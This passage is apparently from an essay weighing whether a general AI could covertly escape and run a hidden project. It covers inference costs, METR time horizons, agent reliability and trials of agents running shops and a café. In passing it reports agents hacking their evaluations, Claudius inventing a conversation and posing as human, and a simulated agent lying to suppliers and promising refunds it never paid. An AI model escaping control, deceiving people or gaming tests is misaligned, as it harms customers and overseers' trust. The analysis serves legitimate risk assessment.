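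Epoch AI's figures show roughly how much this matters. Epoch estimated how many tokens Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, could generate on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The first row of the table shows what the simple formula would give for the same chips at their peak speed.

| Method | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, 2 × active parameters | 660 billion |
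| Epoch AI, 8,000 tokens read per 1,000 written | 20 billion |
| Epoch AI, 25,000 read per 1,000 written | 6 billion |
| Epoch AI, 128,000 read per 1,000 written | 0.5 billion |

With a long history, the simple formula gives a result more than a thousand times too high. The figure of 6.5 million agents is probably less exaggerated, because training runs also use only part of the chips' peak speed. A rough allowance for this suggests that the figure is somewhere between ten and a few hundred times too high. That would leave something like 20,000 to 650,000 agents, which is far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million but still a large workforce.

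Estimates for whole companies and for the world are higher. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate tens of millions for OpenAI alone, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

This partly answers the 2018 post. Training takes so much more compute than running one copy that a developer who has just finished training has enough hardware to run many more. But that hardware is already in use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, so a million extra agents would displace paying customers. A hidden project would have to use far fewer agents.

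### Why long tasks can be expensive

So far the example has assumed that the money spent running an agent each day produces useful work. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has questioned this assumption, starting with the cost of reinforcement learning. Developers can improve a reasoning model by giving it more of this training, or by letting it write more tokens before it answers, which uses more inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used published results for OpenAI's models and found that training compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

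Much of Ord's evidence comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its model o1. On a set of competition maths problems, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. This is roughly half the gain, so matching the gain from inference would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord thinks that developers could afford such large increases only because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and that most further gains from it will have to come from longer reasoning, which the user pays for on every task.

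Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis are weak evidence for this conclusion. Training methods also differ widely in efficiency. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. However, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, and that those outputs cost money to generate.

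In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what AI agents cost per hour of work, where an hour is the amount of work a skilled human does in that time. The estimates came from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The chart shows how that length changes as an agent spends more on tokens. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (OpenAI's o3).

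The models were much more expensive on tasks close to the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 cost up to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, which it failed half the time. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked suspiciously expensive and that METR had only estimated their prices, so the true figures may be several times lower. He also had data for only a few models, all now old.

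These prices matter more to a business than to a covert project. A company won't pay $350 for an hour of work that an employee does for $120, but someone who wants to avoid hiring people might. A thousand hours at that rate would cost $350,000, which is a lot for one person but not for an organised criminal group. Reliability is a bigger obstacle than price, because no agent in Ord's data could be relied on for a thousand-hour task, however much was spent.

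*Agent economics* offers a simple model of how unreliability drives up cost, which its author has since revised. It assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional stretch of work of a certain length. Suppose that length is two hours and that each hour of work costs $5. If every failure means starting again, the expected cost of one success on a task of t hours is

5 × t × 2^(t/2) dollars.

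Using the agent, a two-hour task costs $20, an eight-hour task $640 and a sixteen-hour task about $20,500. Ord's engineer would charge $1,920 for the sixteen-hour task. In this example, the agent is cheaper than the engineer for tasks of up to about nine hours. Making tokens ten times cheaper raises that limit to only about sixteen hours, while making the agent twice as reliable raises it to about eighteen. The model overestimates the cost of an agent that saves its work, since such an agent doesn't have to start over after every mistake. But it still shows why cheap tokens alone would do little for a project that lasts months.

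### Why cheaper tokens don't always mean cheaper tasks

However, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching any given score has fallen very quickly in knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though its general research summary gives a much wider range, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the level of performance.

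In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell less sharply than the token count, to about a third of what it had been.

Epoch AI uses this trend to answer Ord, whose chart included only models that were the best available at release. If a certain job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may slow. Cheap models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the real fall may be smaller.

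These figures show the cost of the same task falling, but people keep giving agents longer and harder tasks. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has risen sharply. Quartz (2026) cites researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab who found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. If the price per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens rises a thousandfold, the bill is a hundred times higher.

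Much of that growth comes from the loop in which an agent works. The model normally receives the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, then after 100 turns the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million tokens.

This is how the agent in the Mistral example could read 25 times as much as it writes. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, and an agent can also shorten its history. A covert project would depend on the price of long tasks, which has fallen less clearly than prices measured on benchmarks.

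### Who pays

Neither an AI nor a criminal using one has to buy the hardware. Most agents run on machines that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and customers pay for the tokens. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at a time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or more than $100 million a day. An extra agent at $39 a day would add less than a millionth to that, though whether anyone would notice it also depends on factors other than cost.

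Customers can spend a lot without any special arrangement. Epoch AI mentions reports that some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would pay for seven agents like the one in the example. A company account or a credit card may therefore be enough for a project with a human behind it.

A customer of a large developer has to follow its rules, and the developer can inspect the traffic and close the account. The developer loses that control when people run an open-weight model on their own servers. Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and it was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. If that lag lasts and companies continue to publish models as they become more capable, anyone with a suitable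 server could run a general AI within about a year of its first appearance. Companies might well decide not to publish one, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Server owners are also hard to track. Five large cloud companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and others held the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that most of the world's supply probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A private copy of Mistral's model needs only eight chips, and regulators who watched only the leading developers would probably miss most of the world's chips.

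An AI acting without a human accomplice would have to obtain a copy of itself and a place to run it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills this requires. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. But AISI used simplified, controlled environments and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Passing a separate test of each skill is also much easier than using all the skills in sequence while the hardware's owner tries to stop it. However, the models AISI tested are now well out of date.

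### Which part of the cost argument survives

Cost remains a strong obstacle to training a general AI in secret. Mistral needed 4,000 GPUs for about two months, and a hidden server with eight of the same GPUs would take about 83 years to do the same work. The leading companies' training runs are larger still. An AI that had escaped onto a few rented machines couldn't use them to train a much more capable successor from scratch. Bostrom's scenario of rapid self-improvement in hiding is therefore hard to believe unless the AI finds a far more efficient method or gains access to someone else's data centre. A state could build its own data centre, but that would be a secret government programme, and it would have to hide thousands of chips.

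The argument is much weaker for running a model that somebody else has already trained. Today's prices don't settle what a general AI would cost to run, because none exists yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The first model that does may be very expensive to run, especially on long tasks. If recent trends continue, that expense would stop people with small budgets from misusing it for a year or two, but it wouldn't stop the developer's own agents or a customer with plenty of money.

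## Carrying out a plan over weeks and months

The sceptics' third premise was that long plans fail because small mistakes pile up. Cheap inference can make it affordable to run an agent for a year, but it doesn't prevent the agent's mistakes from ruining the project. Agents can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023, though most of the evidence for this comes from software, where mistakes are unusually easy to find.

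### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.
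2. An agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it passes through 80 percent.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

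P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

where t is the length of the task, T50 is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

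METR is also strict about what counts as one long task. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

### The series to November 2026

METR (2026) published the first five estimates below in January, when it moved to a larger set of 228 tasks.

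| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
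| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent estimates by up to 20 percent, so the January figures for the newer models are a little too high.

The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the last, about 17-fold. The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, and this change alone made the trend look faster.

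METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the January task set. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the huge interval around Opus 4.6 to this shortage, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times for long tasks are also unreliable, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates.

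In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the next version of METR's chart, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The last row of the table comes from this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the figure in that row and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. So exponential growth had continued on the longer tasks, at least where a program could check the answer.

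### A constant risk of failure

Why should success fall as tasks get longer? Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Perhaps an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

which is the halving rule that *Agent economics* used to work out what failures cost.

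Under this rule, setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50, so the 80 percent horizon should always be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. We can test this with the three measured pairs below, which all come from METR's original task set. The pairs for the first two models are in *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
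|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is too high each time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. The rule comes closer for Mythos Preview, predicting an 80 percent horizon of at least 5 hours when the measured one is about 4. But these agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply. The thirds that METR found for GPT-5 suggest that the agents lack something certain tasks need, and short tasks can need it as well as long ones. Random slips wouldn't make an agent always fail at some tasks and always succeed at others of the same length.

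### A 2,000-hour project

Suppose a covert project takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, roughly a year for one person, and the agent has a 16-hour horizon. Ord's formula gives

S(2,000) = 2^(−2,000/16) = 2^(−125) ≈ 2 × 10^(−38)

which is zero for every practical purpose. METR's curve gives a very different answer. For a model like Mythos, with an 80 percent horizon about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, β is 1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 125), or 0.8 percent. The two curves agree at 16 hours, and no measurement near 2,000 hours exists to choose between them. Anybody who quotes the first number as a proof of safety is quoting the shape of a curve far outside the data.

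That choice has less effect on the number of doublings needed, because both curves pass through 50 percent at the horizon. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings (log₂ 125), or 28 months at four months each. Starting from Astra's 40-hour week, it takes about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and would take three years at the slower rate measured since 2019. A 50 percent chance of success is also poor odds for somebody planning a crime, and by Ord's formula an 80 percent chance needs between one and two more doublings.

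Growth might speed up if AI helps build its successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic, measured on well-specified tests, had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can hardly check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

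Both the tiny probability and the 28 months are misleading, for different reasons. The tiny probability leaves out repair. A person who orders the wrong pump sends it back, and an agent can often do the same. To see how much this matters, split the 2,000 hours into 125 blocks of 16 hours, and let the agent get each block right half the time. Whenever it notices a failure it does the block again, but a failure that it misses ruins the project. If it notices a share c of its failures, the chance that a block ends up right is

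0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c)

and the whole project needs this to happen 125 times.

| Share of failures noticed | Chance of completing all 125 blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^(−38) |
| 90% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 99% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 88% |

The agent is equally bad at the work itself in every row. Repairing its mistakes takes it about twice as many hours, which is a small burden. The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats a second attempt as independent of the first, and GPT-5 failed at some tasks on every attempt. Still, an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes may matter more over a year than the length of its horizon.

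Projects can also be divided into shorter tasks. For example, asking fifty suppliers for prices is a short task done fifty times. The part of a covert project that is long in METR's sense is the work that can't be split up, such as keeping track of why the second supplier dropped out and what the agent told the landlord in March. That work could take much less than 2,000 hours.

The 28-month figure errs in the other direction, because it is based on the assumption that ordinary work is as tidy as METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. It also compares its human times to those of a new hire, who lacks an experienced employee's background. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found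 similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Agents on messier work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that professionals had already completed for pay. The professionals had needed about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. GPT-5, which by then had a horizon of over two hours on METR's tasks, succeeded on fewer. These scores predate every model released in 2026, so they are poor evidence about Astra. They do show that in 2025 agents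 could almost never complete a whole commission, even though their horizons on software tasks were rising fast.

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on deliberately untidy tasks. Its 437 tasks include dirty data files, tools that the agent has to discover, and questions that contain false memories (one asks for a Japanese cartoon but gets details of the monsters wrong). GPT-5 scored highest, at 46 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 37 percent. Across models, taking more steps didn't lead to better results, which weakens the idea that an agent can succeed simply by working for longer. Common failures included exploring too little and making things up. Here too, the strongest models tested dated from 2025.

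In *AgencyBench*, a similar test by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), an agent works through up to five tasks in a row, and its earlier results affect the later ones. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5 percent. The agents had help they wouldn't get in a covert project. Whenever a result fell short, a simulated user told the agent which requirements it had missed and why.

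In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. A criminal who checked on the agent every afternoon could easily intervene once, but an AI acting without a human accomplice would have nobody to intervene.

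Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents succeed without help, which allows a second test of Ord's rule. If the risk of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the success rate for 4-to-8-hour tasks should be about the square of the rate for 2-to-4-hour tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
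|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, OpenAI's estimate | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours, predicted by squaring | 5% | 21% |
| 4–8 hours, OpenAI's estimate | 13% | 35% |

In both months, success rates on the longer tasks were well above the prediction. Together with the low 80 percent horizons, this suggests that actual success rates start lower than Ord's formula implies but fall more slowly as tasks get longer. If so, an agent may be too unreliable to depend on and still complete some long tasks.

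The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. One known cause, Naam writes, is that an expert who already knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the estimates still differ by a factor of three or four.

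His point about speed is also worth taking seriously. Applying Ord's formula to OpenAI's figures implies that the horizon on OpenAI's own work took about seven months to double, while fitting a logistic curve gives about five. Both are slower than METR's 3.6 months, though seven months of data from one company can't establish a trend. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they started to delegate harder work, the figures understate the progress.

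### Planning in a noisy world

These measurements concern what agents can do now. In 2022, the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made an argument that would also apply to much better agents, in their essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They expected AI to become far better than people at tasks with a short horizon and quick feedback. But they argued that over years, the world is so noisy that extra intelligence helps little, because nobody can calculate a plan's consequences that far ahead. Chess and Go reward deep calculation because nothing unexpected happens to the board. Barak and Edelman observed that company heads and political leaders, whose job is long-term strategy, tend to be above average in intelligence but aren't the most intelligent people.

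Noise limits how far ahead a planner can forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that any error in a forecast doubles every week. A planner with information ten times as precise as a rival's can then forecast only log₂(10), or about 3.3, weeks further ahead. A planner with information a thousand times as precise gains about ten weeks. Each further week of foresight requires doubling the precision again.

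The argument works well against Bostrom's AI, which prepares one robust plan in secret and then carries it out, but less well against an agent that never needs to predict far ahead. A company that can't predict next year's market can survive by keeping cash in reserve and revising its plans every week. Money, spare servers and a second supplier are useful in most futures, so an agent can gather them without knowing which future it will get. By repeatedly applying short-term skill, an agent can achieve much of what a long plan was supposed to achieve.

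Another reply is that an AI may have advantages other than foresight. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario succeed through sheer numbers, and many copies could pursue different versions of a project and drop the ones that fail. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human with good short-term AI tools should be able to keep up with an AI strategist. This is plausible for two companies that know they are rivals, but the people who might stop a covert project don't know they have a rival.

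So noise limits an AI that relies on planning far ahead, but it doesn't rule out success for one that patiently adjusts its plan as it goes. How well that works depends on how quickly and clearly the AI can tell that a step has gone wrong.

### Why checkable work advances fastest

In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The goal is clear and mistakes are easy to see, because the copy either behaves like the original or doesn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that current agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. In its wider assessment of spring 2026, METR also found that agents could finish projects of days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker where the work called for strategic judgement or stealth.

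Easy verification helps an agent both in training and in use. In training, it supplies the scores that reinforcement learning depends on, which is why Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in coding and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. In use, the agent can run the check itself, which puts it near the bottom of the repair table, where failures rarely go unnoticed.

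A test that is easy to run still measures only what its designers thought to check. METR found that in some runs on long tasks that appeared successful, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Such cheating raises the score but leaves the job undone, so an agent running a real project gains nothing by cheating on its own tests.

Models do much worse on tasks for which nobody can write a good test. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results vary within technical work too. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25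 percent of those that involved writing software to serve models, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports. TechRadar adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent left alone would miss these mistakes.

Most steps in a covert project give slow, ambiguous feedback. An agent that can test its code every ten seconds gets more than 8,000 results a day. If it writes to a supplier and waits two days for each answer, it gets about 180 a year, and a faster model doesn't shorten the wait. A supplier who stops replying may be on holiday, have found a better customer or have become suspicious, and each possibility calls for a different next move. The agent also can't start again from a clean copy, as it can with a program, because the supplier remembers the first email.

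Some of the work would still suit an agent very well. It could keep the accounts, build a company website or write the software that controls a machine, and find most of its mistakes before they did any harm. Mistakes in judging people or half-finished physical work would be much harder to correct in time, so a human accomplice who could tell when a supplier was getting nervous might help as much as several doublings of the agent's time horizon.

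## Getting money, access and people

An agent has to get an accomplice from outside, just as it has to get a bank account or a set of keys. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised this dependence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they distinguished capability, which is what a system could do if nothing stood in its way, from power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. They argued that an AI has only as much power as people allow. They expected people to hand over access slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work and are most careful where mistakes would have serious consequences.

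If they are right, a model could be capable of running a laboratory years before anyone gave it access to one. But their argument about speed concerns organisations in general. Caution at most firms would not stop a covert project that has found one careless owner.

At least one company has already given an AI agent money and access to business accounts. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month. It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna also controls the shop's banking, email, bookkeeping and security cameras, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering other people Pion, the platform behind its businesses. Pion gives an agent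 email, a phone, banking, a browser and computers to work on, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

This is weak evidence about how fast access is spreading, because Andon Labs exists to run such experiments and Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. It is better evidence about how access spreads. Luna's owners gave it all its access at once, before it had sold anything, rather than gradually as they might with a new employee. They also promised to monitor every interaction, which a less curious owner might not do.

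### An office shop run by Claude

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether a language model can keep a simulated vending-machine business going over a long period. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar test the two companies later ran, selling real snacks.

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. The first phase lasted a month, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism.

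Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for harmful substances, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

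It also invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and then wrote as if it were human, promising to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this.

Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler, since Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. The first phase therefore tested commercial judgement much more than the ability to deal with strangers.

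The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records about customers and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it grew to three cities. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Nobody had trained a model for shopkeeping. Much of the improvement came from software around the model, as with the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, though the model had changed too.

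Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the executive shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. If so, a large team of copies might also fail to catch one another's mistakes.

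Claudius was still easy to manipulate. It was ready to sign an onion futures contract, which US law specifically forbids, and it offered a colleague a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius announced that the colleague had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

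Anthropic blames much of this on training the model to be helpful, which made it behave more like a friend than a business. That weakness may not last. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that the agent in one vending-machine simulation promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Such an agent would be harder to cheat, but it would probably also lose suppliers faster.

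The amounts of money were small. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven vending machines had total sales of just over $14,000, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 per machine, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and was a much bigger test. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was instructed only to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

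After five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same, according to etailment. A reporter from the news site SFGATE found nobody else in the shop on a sunny afternoon. Luna was charging $48 for a book with a list price of $25.

The shop's true loss is almost certainly larger than the $40,000 missing from its budget. If its revenue went back into the same budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent for that time comes to $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which leaves $2,500 for the stock, the mural and the wages of two full-time workers. That is far too little, so Andon Labs was almost certainly paying some of the bills separately.

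Better pricing alone wouldn't have saved the business. Even at a 50% gross margin, $20,000 of sales would have covered only half the AI bill, leaving nothing for rent. Luna's AI costs averaged about $130 a day, more than three times the uncached cost in the Mistral example.

The café in Stockholm has done no better. In April 2026, Andon Labs put it under the control of Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,660, in the first two weeks. By the time of Republic World's report, total sales were only a little over $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off costs, which left some hope that the business would settle down. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported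 that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's sales.

Some of Mona's mistakes showed a lack of practical kitchen knowledge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

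An agent with real money has twice failed to cover its costs running a business from physical premises, and none of these agents ever controlled more money than its owners gave it at the start. These trials therefore don't support the claim that a general AI would easily fund itself. They don't rule it out either, because plenty of people also lose money on shops and cafés, and no human manager ran an identical shop for comparison. A covert project might also choose a business without rent. Karnofsky's AIs might make money through quantitative finance, which these trials didn't test.

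An agent with a rich backer has less need to earn money. A shop that loses $40,000 in five months is a commercial failure, but for such an agent it is a fairly cheap way to keep premises, staff and a supplier list.

### How much the agents did themselves

Petersson describes his businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), though people still do the physical work. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Petersson has a commercial interest in this description, and other accounts make the agents look less independent.

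An SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes. But in a post for Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claimed to make most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input. A language model's account of its own work isn't reliable evidence, and the reporter may have been biased by annoyance at having to buy a soft drink by telephone.

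| Trial | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Chose stock, set prices, dealt with customers | Filled the shelves, checked purchases, rescued it from bad deals |
| Andon Market | Designed the shop, ordered goods, chose and scheduled staff | Signed the lease, provided the money, employed the staff, served on the shop floor |
| Andon Café | Found suppliers, arranged contracts, applied for permits, chose staff | Passed identity checks, made the coffee, caught bad orders |

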